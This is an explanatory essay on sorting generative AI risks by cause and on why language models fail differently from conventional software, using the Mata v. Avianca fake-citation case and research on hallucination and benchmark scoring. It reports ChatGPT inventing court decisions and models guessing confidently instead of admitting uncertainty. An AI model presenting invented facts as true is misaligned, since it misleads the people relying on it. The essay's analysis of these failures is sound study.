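# Sorting the risks of generative AI by cause, and why generative systems fail differently from other software

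## What does it mean to sort AI risks by cause?

Generative AI means models that produce new text, images, audio, video or code, and the products that companies build on them. People who study or regulate these systems list what can go wrong, but the lists soon grow too long to use unless they are organized. One common way to organize them is a causal taxonomy, which sorts risks by what causes them. A risk is misuse if a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. It is a malfunction if the system causes harm by behaving in a way its developer or user did not intend. It is structural if the harm arises from many actors or systems interacting and no single one of them could have prevented it.

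Other lists sort risks by the kind of damage, the area of use, the model's abilities or the content of its output. For *The AI Risk Repository*, a database run from MIT, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) had extracted 1,612 risks from 65 classifications by March 2025. They wanted to merge the classifications into a single scheme but could not, because some sorted risks by when or why they occur, others sorted them by the hazard or harm itself, and the two sets of categories did not map onto each other. They built two taxonomies instead, one by cause and one by domain.

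### Mata v. Avianca

In February 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca asked the federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that it missed the two-year limit for lawsuits under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents to show that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that limit. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which he thought was a "super search engine".

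According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his point and then typed requests such as "show me more cases". It returned summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had issued. Schwartz was not admitted to practise before that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed and filed the paper on 1 March 2023 without reading any of the decisions it cited.

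Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Nobody on Mata's side withdrew the filing. When Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions, LoDuca filed excerpts that had also come from ChatGPT. The excerpt from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* named a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish", and the text broke off without a conclusion. Schwartz could not find the full decision when he looked for it, but he kept quiet. He did not admit to the court that the chatbot had made cases up until 25 May. The lawyers eventually acknowledged six invented decisions.

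Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith because they had avoided the truth and made misleading statements to him. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had come clean in March or April. In his order of 22 June 2023, published as *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), he imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also required them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that Castel also dismissed Mata's suit.

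The case became the standard reference for hallucination in court. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, lists two earlier cases, a Brazilian electoral case from April 2023 and an Australian appeal from May 2023. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* for the later figure. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third.

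These are counts of court decisions. With some exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so fake citations that nobody noticed are not counted. In an analysis quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found that most of the U.S. cases involve people who represent themselves, not lawyers.

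The consequences can go well beyond a $5,000 fine. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in the same New York court, in which a defence lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He filed more false citations while the court was questioning him. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

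### Risk, risk source, event and harm

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the general standard known as ISO 31000, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect may be good or bad, and a risk exists only in relation to someone's objectives. A risk source is an "element which alone or in combination has the potential to give rise to risk". An event is an occurrence or change in circumstances, its consequence is an outcome that affects objectives, and a control is a measure that maintains or modifies the risk.

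ISO/IEC 23894 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides guidance for organisations that develop, deploy or use AI. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), organisations should use it alongside ISO 31000 and identify risks by reviewing their AI-related objectives and risk sources.

In *Mata* the court's objective was to decide on real law. The risk sources included a model that could generate a convincing citation whether or not the case existed, the firm's thin database subscription, and LoDuca's habit of signing what a trusted colleague had written. None of the three would have been enough alone, which is presumably why ISO included the words "in combination". The event was the filing of 1 March. It was also a risk source, as ISO notes an event can be, because it led to Castel's order to produce the cases, which led to a second round of fakes. The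 main control was the federal rule that makes a lawyer answer for the accuracy of what he files, and it failed until the other side checked.

ISO 31000 does not define hazard or harm. Those terms come from product safety, where an early ISO/IEC guide defined a hazard as "a potential source of harm". The guide's 2014 edition, as reproduced in IADC's drilling industry glossary entry *Harm*, limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. By that definition, *Mata* contains hardly any harm, because the invented citations injured nobody and damaged no property.

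Writers on AI have therefore broadened the definition of harm. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue for people who write safety standards, defines harm as any negative event or social development that brings damage or loss to people, property or the environment. It uses the EU AI Act's definition of risk, which is the probability that harm occurs combined with its severity. It treats "hazard" and "risk source" as essentially the same. The difference between definitions of "risk" matters more, because a risk can be an opportunity under ISO 31000 but not under the AI Act.

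### The chain from data to harm

Gipiškis and colleagues point out that, by these definitions, risk sources causally precede harms. For generative AI, one can draw the path from source to harm as a chain of six links.

| Link | In *Mata v. Avianca* | Categories for someone who sorts by this link |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text from which the model learned what a citation looks like | Biased data, poisoned data, private data |
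| Model | Generated "Varghese" and the other decisions | False output, dangerous capability |
| Product | ChatGPT, a chat service that a lawyer took for a search engine | Chatbot, search tool, autonomous agent |
| User | Schwartz, who searched, and LoDuca, who signed | Deliberate misuse, careless use |
| Harm | Wasted time and money, lost arguments, damaged reputations | Financial loss, loss of privacy, injury |
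| Affected person | Avianca, the court, the judges falsely named, Mata | Customer, bystander, society at large |

Whoever builds a classification has to choose which link in the causal chain to sort by. Sorting by user puts *Mata* under careless legal work, and sorting by model puts it under false output; both are correct. Slattery and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to merge their sources. "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" describes what people did and "Noisy Training Data" describes an ingredient, so neither can be reworded into a subcategory of the other. A causal taxonomy takes its categories from the early links in the chain, while a taxonomy of harms takes them from the end.

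The links in the chain are a simplification, because one case can involve several harms. In *Mata*, Castel listed the opponent's wasted money, the court's lost time, the client's missed arguments, damage to the reputations of judges whose names ChatGPT had used, cynicism about the courts, and the temptation for a future litigant to defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Some of these follow from others. Makers of medical devices have the same problem. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, observes that what looks like one harm is usually a series of causes, each of which meets the definition of harm. Whoever draws the chain therefore partly decides where the causes end and the harm begins.

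### What makes a classification usable

If the categories overlap, two careful people can file the same risk in different places, and the totals mean little. Categories usually overlap because they refer to different links in the causal chain. *Mata* fits three categories in the domain taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues: false or misleading information, which refers to the output; overreliance and unsafe use, which refers to the user; and lack of capability or robustness, which refers to the model.

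The categories should also cover every case. Adding an "other" category is an easy way to ensure this, and its size shows how much the remaining categories leave out. In the causal taxonomy of Slattery and colleagues, the coders (the people who assign the labels) put 20% of risks under "other" when classifying who or what caused the risk, and 31% when classifying whether it was intended. The 31% is partly due to sources that don't specify intent.

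A scheme can also be judged by how often coders agree when they use it. The raw percentage overstates reliability, because people who guess also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two coders label 100 incidents as caused either by a human or by an AI, and each uses both labels equally often. If they guessed, they would agree on about 50. If they actually agree on 80, that is 30 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 50 more, so kappa is 0.6.

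*Mata* shows that coders can disagree over a small question of classification. Charlotin's entry for the case records ten fabricated decisions, seven misrepresented ones and one false quotation. Castel's opinion gives the same totals if one includes the citations inside "Varghese" and counts two decisions with real names but wrong references as misrepresented. Castel placed those two among the decisions that do not exist, so a coder who followed him would report twelve fabricated decisions and five misrepresented ones.

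How much it matters that categories overlap depends on what the classification is for. Gipiškis and colleagues concede that some of their items belong in several categories, and they decline to call the result a taxonomy. The overlap does little harm in their case because they wrote a checklist for safety engineers, who lose little time if an item appears twice but could overlook a risk if it is missing. A regulator who wants to know whether one type of incident is growing faster than another needs categories that don't overlap, because counting incidents twice would distort the comparison.

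Overlap also depends on how many labels a risk can have. If each risk gets one label, the categories add up to 100%, but whoever classifies *Mata* must choose between the chatbot and the lawyers as the cause. If the scheme allows several labels, they can record both, but the totals then exceed the number of cases. Charlotin assigns several labels when he records fabrication, false quotation and misrepresentation for a single filing.

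A faceted scheme replaces the single list with several independent questions, each with its own short set of answers. Charlotin's database has columns for the party who used the AI, the tool and the outcome, so a reader can find every case in which a lawyer used ChatGPT and paid a fine. Slattery and colleagues use three facets in their causal taxonomy: entity (human or AI), intent (intentional or unintentional) and timing (before or after deployment). Each facet also allows "other" as a third answer, which makes 27 combinations. A flat list would need 27 categories to make the same distinctions. Facets do not resolve hard cases, but they can limit the disagreement to one question. Two coders might disagree about whether a human or an AI caused the trouble in *Mata* but agree that it happened after deployment.

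### What "causal" claims

To place a risk in a causal taxonomy, a coder reads a description of the risk and judges what caused it. The coder does not measure a causal effect as a researcher in medicine or economics would, by comparing what happened with some factor present to what would have happened without it. To measure the effect of chatbots on fake citations, for example, a researcher could give one group of lawyers a chatbot and a similar group an ordinary database, and then compare their briefs.

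Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it, rather than making that judgement themselves. They report that 41% of risks are caused by an AI and 39% by a human. These percentages describe how the risks were framed in 65 documents, and do not show that machines and people are about equally to blame.

It is easy to make a similar mistake with Charlotin's quarterly figures, because the counts alone can't establish why cases fell. He attributes the fall largely to better models and tools, and he may well be right. But judges were also imposing heavier penalties by 2026, and lawyers had had three years to hear about *Mata*, both of which could also have contributed.

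The judgement also depends on who makes it and for what purpose. Castel was applying a rule that lawyers vouch for the contents of the papers they present to the court, so he looked for the source of the fake cases in what Schwartz and LoDuca did and failed to do. An OpenAI engineer reviewing the same case would have started with the model.

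## How do conventional software and classical machine learning fail?

When engineers diagnose a failure in a computer system, they distinguish the defect from its effects. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define three terms in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

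### A wrong comparison sign

Suppose a bank lends only to people who earn at least £30,000 a year, but a programmer writes the rule as `income > 30000` instead of `income >= 30000`. The wrong operator is the fault. Both versions of the rule give the same answer for an applicant who earns £25,000 or £40,000, so the fault has no effect on them. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant. An applicant who earns exactly £30,000 activates it. The program then stores "not eligible" in memory, which is the error. The service fails when the bank sends the applicant a rejection letter.

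Some errors never become failures. If the same applicant also has an unpaid debt that rules out a loan, the bank would have rejected them anyway, so nobody outside sees anything wrong. Errors can also spread. If the bank's credit card system reads "not eligible" from the loan program, the loan program's failure becomes an external fault for the card system.

Dormant faults can be expensive. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, mentions the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

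The loan rule is easy to repair. The bank's engineers reproduce the failure by entering an income of £30,000, which the program rejects every time. They find the fault by following the calculation line by line until a value comes out wrong, and they patch it by adding one character. Then they write a regression test that enters £30,000 and checks that the program approves it, and they run it with all the earlier tests to confirm that the patch broke nothing else.

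Most of this work depends on knowing the right answer. A test oracle is any means of determining whether an output is correct. Here, the oracle is the bank's lending policy, which is also the program's specification. The engineers can reproduce the rejection without the policy, but they need it to call the rejection a failure. To locate the fault, they must know what each intermediate value should have been, and to patch it, they must know that the policy includes people who earn exactly £30,000. The new regression test has the correct answer written into it. For the older tests, the engineers can use the previous version of the program as the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) points out that regression testing assumes the previous version was right about everything the engineers did not mean to change.

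A tester can usually recognize a crash as a failure without reading any specification. Barr and colleagues call this kind of general knowledge an implicit oracle.

### Conventional bugs that are harder to fix

The loan bug is easy to find partly because it appears every time. *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (Gray, 1985) calls such bugs Bohrbugs, because they are solid like the Bohr atom, and contrasts them with Heisenbugs, which go away when someone looks at them.

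Many Heisenbugs come from timing. Suppose a bank has £10,000 left to lend this month and two branches each process an £8,000 loan at the same moment. If both programs read the remaining budget before either subtracts its loan, both approve, and the bank lends £6,000 more than its budget. If one program runs a fraction of a second later, it correctly rejects the loan. When an engineer adds code to record each step, the programs slow slightly, which may make the bug disappear.

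Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which made machines designed to keep running when parts failed. He conjectured that most faults in mature software are Heisenbugs, because testing and months of use have already removed the bugs that appear on every attempt. He guessed that Tandem's four million lines of code still contained several thousand bugs. Yet by his figures, an average system ran for 50 years between outages caused by software. He credited the design of the machines, in which a second process could take over and retry a failed operation. A system can therefore keep running despite a bug engineers cannot reproduce, although they may never find the line that causes it.

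A vague specification causes a different problem. If the lending policy does not mention bonuses, two engineers can disagree about whether a person with a £28,000 salary and a £3,000 bonus should get a loan, and reading the code won't settle it. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A program can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case they place the fault in the specification. According to Barr and colleagues, most industrial testers don't even have a formal specification and check outputs by hand.

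A system can also fail when none of its parts does. In the MIT lecture slides *Software System Safety*, Leveson (2004) uses a computer-controlled chemical reactor as an example of an "accident with no component failures". She attributes such accidents to interactions in complex, tightly coupled systems.

The loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander seems to have been similar. According to *The role of software in spacecraft accidents* (2017), a summary of a paper by Leveson, engineers knew that the touchdown sensors gave a brief false signal when the landing legs opened, but the software requirements did not mention it. The best guess is that the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground. If so, the sensors behaved as engineers expected and the software met its written requirements, so the accident is hard to assign to a single cause. Once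 engineers understand the accident, though, they can easily fix the fault by adding the missing requirement and writing code that ignores the false signal.

### Learning the rule from data

Suppose the bank drops its income rule and trains a model on 50,000 past loans, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted". This is classical machine learning, in which a model returns a label, score or number from a fixed set or range. Training adjusts the model's many numerical weights until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible.

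Programmers still write the training code, which can have ordinary bugs. But when a model rejects a loan applicant who would have repaid, there may be no single line of code or weight that caused the error, as there is when a programmer types the wrong comparison sign. In *Machine Learning Testing*, a survey of 144 papers, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) write that the defect may be in the data, the training code or the software library that code uses. Low accuracy typically comes from several of these together.

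The bank also has no specification that would settle individual cases. If it could write down exactly which applicants will repay, it would not need the model. Sculley and colleagues observe that developers need machine learning precisely when they cannot express the behaviour they want in ordinary code without relying on outside data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore define correctness as a probability:

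E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)]

Here x is a case drawn at random from future data, h(x) is the model's prediction and c(x) is the true label. Developers don't have future data, so they estimate this probability on a test set of labelled cases kept out of training. If the bank tests its model on 2,000 past loans and the model gets 1,900 right, the estimate is 95%, with a margin of sampling error of about one percentage point.

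The 100 mistakes in the test are therefore not 100 bugs. If the bank asked for 95% accuracy, the model meets that requirement even though it misjudges one applicant in twenty. An engineer can reproduce any of these mistakes by entering the same application into the same model, but has no obvious line of code to correct.

The labels serve as the test oracle, and they can be expensive because companies often pay outside firms to produce them by hand. Developers who lack labels can check relations between outputs instead. For example, if an applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, the predicted chance of repayment should probably not fall. Developers can also run several models on the same input and investigate when the answers differ. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepXplore, a tool that makes this kind of comparison, revealed thousands of incorrect behaviours in self-driving systems.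 Matching answers may still be wrong, however, and *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) warns that separate systems can make the same errors. Machine learning has made programs without an oracle more common, but the paper traces the problem back to work on conventional software in 1982.

Machine learning models are also harder to repair. Suppose the bank finds that its model misjudges self-employed applicants, so it adds 500 of their loans to the training data and retrains the model. Retraining can adjust every weight, so decisions about salaried applicants may change too. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It applies to changes in the inputs, the choice of data and the training settings.

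A regression test can still compare error rates before and after the change, but the rate can stay the same even when the new model gets different cases wrong. If the old and new models each make 100 mistakes on the test set and only 70 are the same, 30 applicants who used to get the right answer now get the wrong one.

Even correcting an error in a model's input data can make its predictions worse. Suppose a credit agency has been overstating its scores by 20 points and corrects the mistake without telling the bank. The bank's model learned from the overstated scores, so its predictions may suddenly become less accurate.

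### Distribution shift, spurious correlation and adversarial examples

An estimate from a test set is only useful if future cases resemble the test cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can happen because the economy changes, the bank starts advertising to younger people, or a supplier changes the format of a data feed. Zhang and colleagues write that test data usually do not fully represent future data, and recommend that developers continue testing after deployment.

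Distribution shift does more damage if the model has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a cause of it. Suppose many of the bank's past defaults came from people who applied through a broker, but they defaulted because they lost their jobs when a factory in the broker's town closed. The model may still learn to mark down everyone who uses a broker. Sculley and colleagues note that when two inputs are strongly correlated, many training methods credit both equally or even pick the one that is not the cause.

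A test set drawn from the same past loans will not reveal this mistake, because the broker's customers defaulted in that data too. The mistake appears only when the correlation no longer holds, for instance when the broker opens offices in richer towns.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly in order to make the model give a wrong answer. An attacker might change the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that an image classifier returns a different label. To measure resistance to this, Zhang and colleagues call a model locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every altered input x′ within a chosen distance δ of x:

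‖x − x′‖ ≤ δ implies h(x) = h(x′)

The distance might be the largest change to any single pixel, or the straight-line distance between the two images treated as points in space. An adversarial example shows that the model is not robust at x.

Test accuracy is a poor measure of this risk because it is an average over ordinary cases, while an attacker looks for the worst case and can try many alterations until one works. Developers can test some alterations themselves, but there are too many to test them all. Mathematical proofs can cover every alteration within δ, but Zhang and colleagues note that such methods scale poorly.

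### A fraud classifier that gets worse without changing

Distribution shift can make a model much less useful even if the model handles each type of case as well as before. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to flag fraudulent payments. The classifier flags 90% of fraudulent payments, so its sensitivity is 90%. It also wrongly flags 5% of honest payments, so its specificity is 95%. The bank's staff investigate every flagged payment, so they care about precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

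The bank introduces the classifier during a wave of fraud, when 10% of the payments it screens are fraudulent. Later the wave passes and the share falls to 1%. For every 10,000 payments, the results are:

| | 10% fraud | 1% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Frauds flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Honest payments | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Honest payments flagged | 450 | 495 |
| All payments flagged | 1,350 | 585 |
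| Precision | 900 / 1,350 ≈ 67% | 90 / 585 ≈ 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

At first, two out of three investigations uncover a fraud. Later, only about one in seven does, and the rest waste staff time and annoy honest customers. Nobody has changed the code or the weights. The program reports no error, so Avižienis and colleagues would call this an unsignaled failure. Accuracy rises slightly, because honest payments are easier for this classifier to get right and there are now more of them, so a team that watched only accuracy would think the classifier had improved.

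Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model predicts each label with how often that label turns out to be true. This simple check would catch the problem. During the wave, the classifier flags 13.5% of payments when 10% are fraudulent, and afterwards it flags 5.85% when 1% are. The check is crude, because a model that flagged a random 1% of payments would pass it.

Once the team notices the problem, it has no faulty line of code to fix. It could raise the score at which the classifier flags a payment. But to get precision back to 67% without missing more frauds, it would have to cut the share of honest payments flagged from 5% to about 0.45%. Raising the threshold usually makes the classifier miss more frauds, so the bank would probably have to accept a compromise between precision and missed frauds, or train a better model.

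The example is also more favorable than real conditions because it assumes that fraud becomes rarer but otherwise looks the same. In practice, criminals change their methods, which would alter the sensitivity too.

### What classical machine learning keeps

This classifier can only answer "fraud" or "honest", so the bank knows in advance that it can fail in two ways, by missing a fraud or by flagging an honest payment. The bank can estimate what each mistake costs, and engineers can limit the damage in advance. Sculley and colleagues recommend caps on automatic actions, so the bank might limit how many payments the system can block in an hour and alert a person when it reaches that limit.

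The output can usually be checked against a label, too. Customers report payments they did not make and confirm those they did, so the bank can recalculate its error rates on recent data. Some labels arrive late or never. A bank that rejects a loan application, for example, does not find out whether the applicant would have repaid. But when a label does arrive, checking the prediction only requires comparing two entries in a table.

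## Why can a generative model be wrong without containing a bug?

A language model, the kind of generative model behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting how a text will continue. The text can be false even when the code works exactly as its programmers intended, because a likely continuation is not always true.

### How a model writes a sentence

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. It picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

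The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers run the model over a huge body of text. For each token, the training program computes a loss of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss, so the model's probabilities come to resemble the frequencies in the text.

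Engineers call the random choice of a token sampling, and they control it with a setting called temperature. If token *i* has the score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 changes them to 67% and 33%, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to 94% and 6%. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the formula and always takes the token with the highest score.

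None of these steps tests whether the sentence is true. An engineer could have checked every multiplication that produced the fake "Varghese" decision in *Mata* and found them all correct.

### Output without an answer key

A bank can eventually check most of its fraud classifier's labels with its customers. But thousands of letters would satisfy a request to a chatbot for a letter of condolence, and nobody has a list of them, so the tester has no test oracle. Answers to legal questions are only a little easier to check. An answer to Schwartz's question about bankruptcy could name the right treaty but summarize it badly and invent one case.

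Testers therefore use substitutes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes dozens of other benchmarks on the website for *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, its test of factual knowledge. Some run automated tests on the model's work. HealthBench grades 5,000 health conversations against rubrics written by physicians. For interactive 3D scenes, voters compare two results without knowing which model made each, and their votes produce a ranking.

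These methods all measure something narrower than correctness. Automated tests cover only what their writers thought to check, and voters may only be choosing the better of two bad scenes. A rubric can miss serious hallucinations. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, three judges grade each document against a list of criteria. The current version also checks each document against the source documents, and one that contains a serious hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

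A second language model can do much of the work of grading, such as reading thousands of answers, judging their tone and comparing them with a reference document. But a human or model grader with no information about "Varghese" still has to look it up.

Testers can also create an artificial world in which they know every fact. *HalluWorld* (2026) does this, so testers can check any statement a model makes about its worlds. But a model that describes a small grid world accurately may still invent court cases.

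### From judging statements to generating them

Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argues that errors like this follow from the statistics of training, even if the training data contain no errors.

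They start with an easier task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier sees one statement at a time and has to say whether it is valid. Half of the statements come from the distribution of valid training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as this classifier. It answers "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

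err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of Is-It-Valid questions it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total probability those statements have in the training distribution.

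The proof bounds the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. Half of the test statements are valid and half are errors, so 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ equals the share of valid text that the classifier rejects plus the share of errors it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates accepted errors at least as often as their share of all errors. For the rejected valid text, if the training distribution puts 30% of its probability on statements below this threshold, a calibrated model also puts 30% there. Each of the valid statements among them has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30% must be on errors.

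For birthdays, each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%, in the version of the theorem that includes questions. If a perfectly calibrated model misjudges 20% of Is-It-Valid questions, it generates errors at least 39% of the time. The bound is useless for true-or-false questions, which have only one wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple choice.

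### Facts that appear once

A model can learn spelling from patterns in other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from anything else in the data. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20%, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

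Some people appear more than once in a long series of birthdays. If a fifth of the entries so far are for people who have appeared only once, then about a fifth of the next entries will probably be for people who have not appeared at all. Neither a reader nor a model can learn those people's birthdays from the earlier entries. The idea behind this estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

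err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20%, perfect calibration and a billion examples, the bound is about 19%. With a million examples it is about 8%, so the simple rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to the singleton rate, so in this setting the bound is not far from the best possible.

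Hallucination should be more common in practice than some of the assumptions imply, because real training data contain errors and real facts can be phrased in many ways. The most important assumption is calibration. A program that looks up a fixed set of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They expect base models to be well calibrated, because if rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would reduce the loss, training could still improve the model.

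The theory also needs someone to decide which statements are valid. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala does not define truth separately from the source of the training data. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is not in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid ones and errors, but it takes the division as given, so a tester who wants to apply the inequality to legal briefs still has to find an oracle.

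Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications in their framework. A biography counts as one error whether it has one wrong date or twenty. If a user asks about "phones" and means landlines, an answer about mobile phones is unhelpful, but it can't be classified as an error because the intended meaning isn't in the question.

They stress that their argument applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, including models that do not predict one word at a time. Generating sentences a different way would therefore not remove the problem.

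### Why later training may leave the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and give better answers. This post-training could teach a model to express uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks reward guessing instead, because they award one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

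"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence target *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point, and "I don't know" earns zero. At a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is above 90%. The paper recommends adding this rule to established benchmarks, because one more specialized hallucination test would have little influence while many other benchmarks score only accuracy.

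The arithmetic shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but not how much scores influence what developers train. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) offers some indirect evidence by counting how often models gave a wrong answer instead of refusing when a question was beyond their knowledge. Of the questions they did not get right, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini gave wrong answers to 98–99%, while the small GPT-5 models, nano and mini, did so for only 3–4%. Anthropic's Claude models averaged 11%, and Google's smaller Gemma models ranged from 89% to 97%.

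Differences this large suggest that guessing depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. They fit less well with Kalai and colleagues' claim that only new scoring rules can solve the problem, because OpenAI seems to have reduced guessing in its small models while most major benchmarks still rewarded it.

### How often models hallucinate in 2026

Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. The benchmark tests models on factual questions about business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and the sciences, and they can decline to answer. Its hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Both Gemini models ran at their "High" setting.

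Carbon's 11% hallucination rate does not mean that 11% of its answers were false. Carbon also had a net score of 54, on a scale that adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, and gave partial answers or none to the remaining 36%.

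A model can also get a low rate by refusing to answer almost every question it is unsure about, even if it knows little. On the older version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, but it is a small model and was not among the three most accurate. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model on both versions, with 68% on the new one. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so a lower score on it does not mean that a model got worse.

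Refusals complicate other measurements too. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models, with about 40,000 responses from each, and counted the software packages they recommended that do not exist. Invented names ranged from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. But GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.51% of the requests, and its share of responses with an invented package was the lowest of the five, at 2.15%.

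In 2024, the best model in an earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, invented 3.59% of the packages it mentioned. The best of the five newer models did no better, although none of the five is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Chatbots usually sample their output, so users expect some variation when they repeat a question. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

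In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Alibaba's large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

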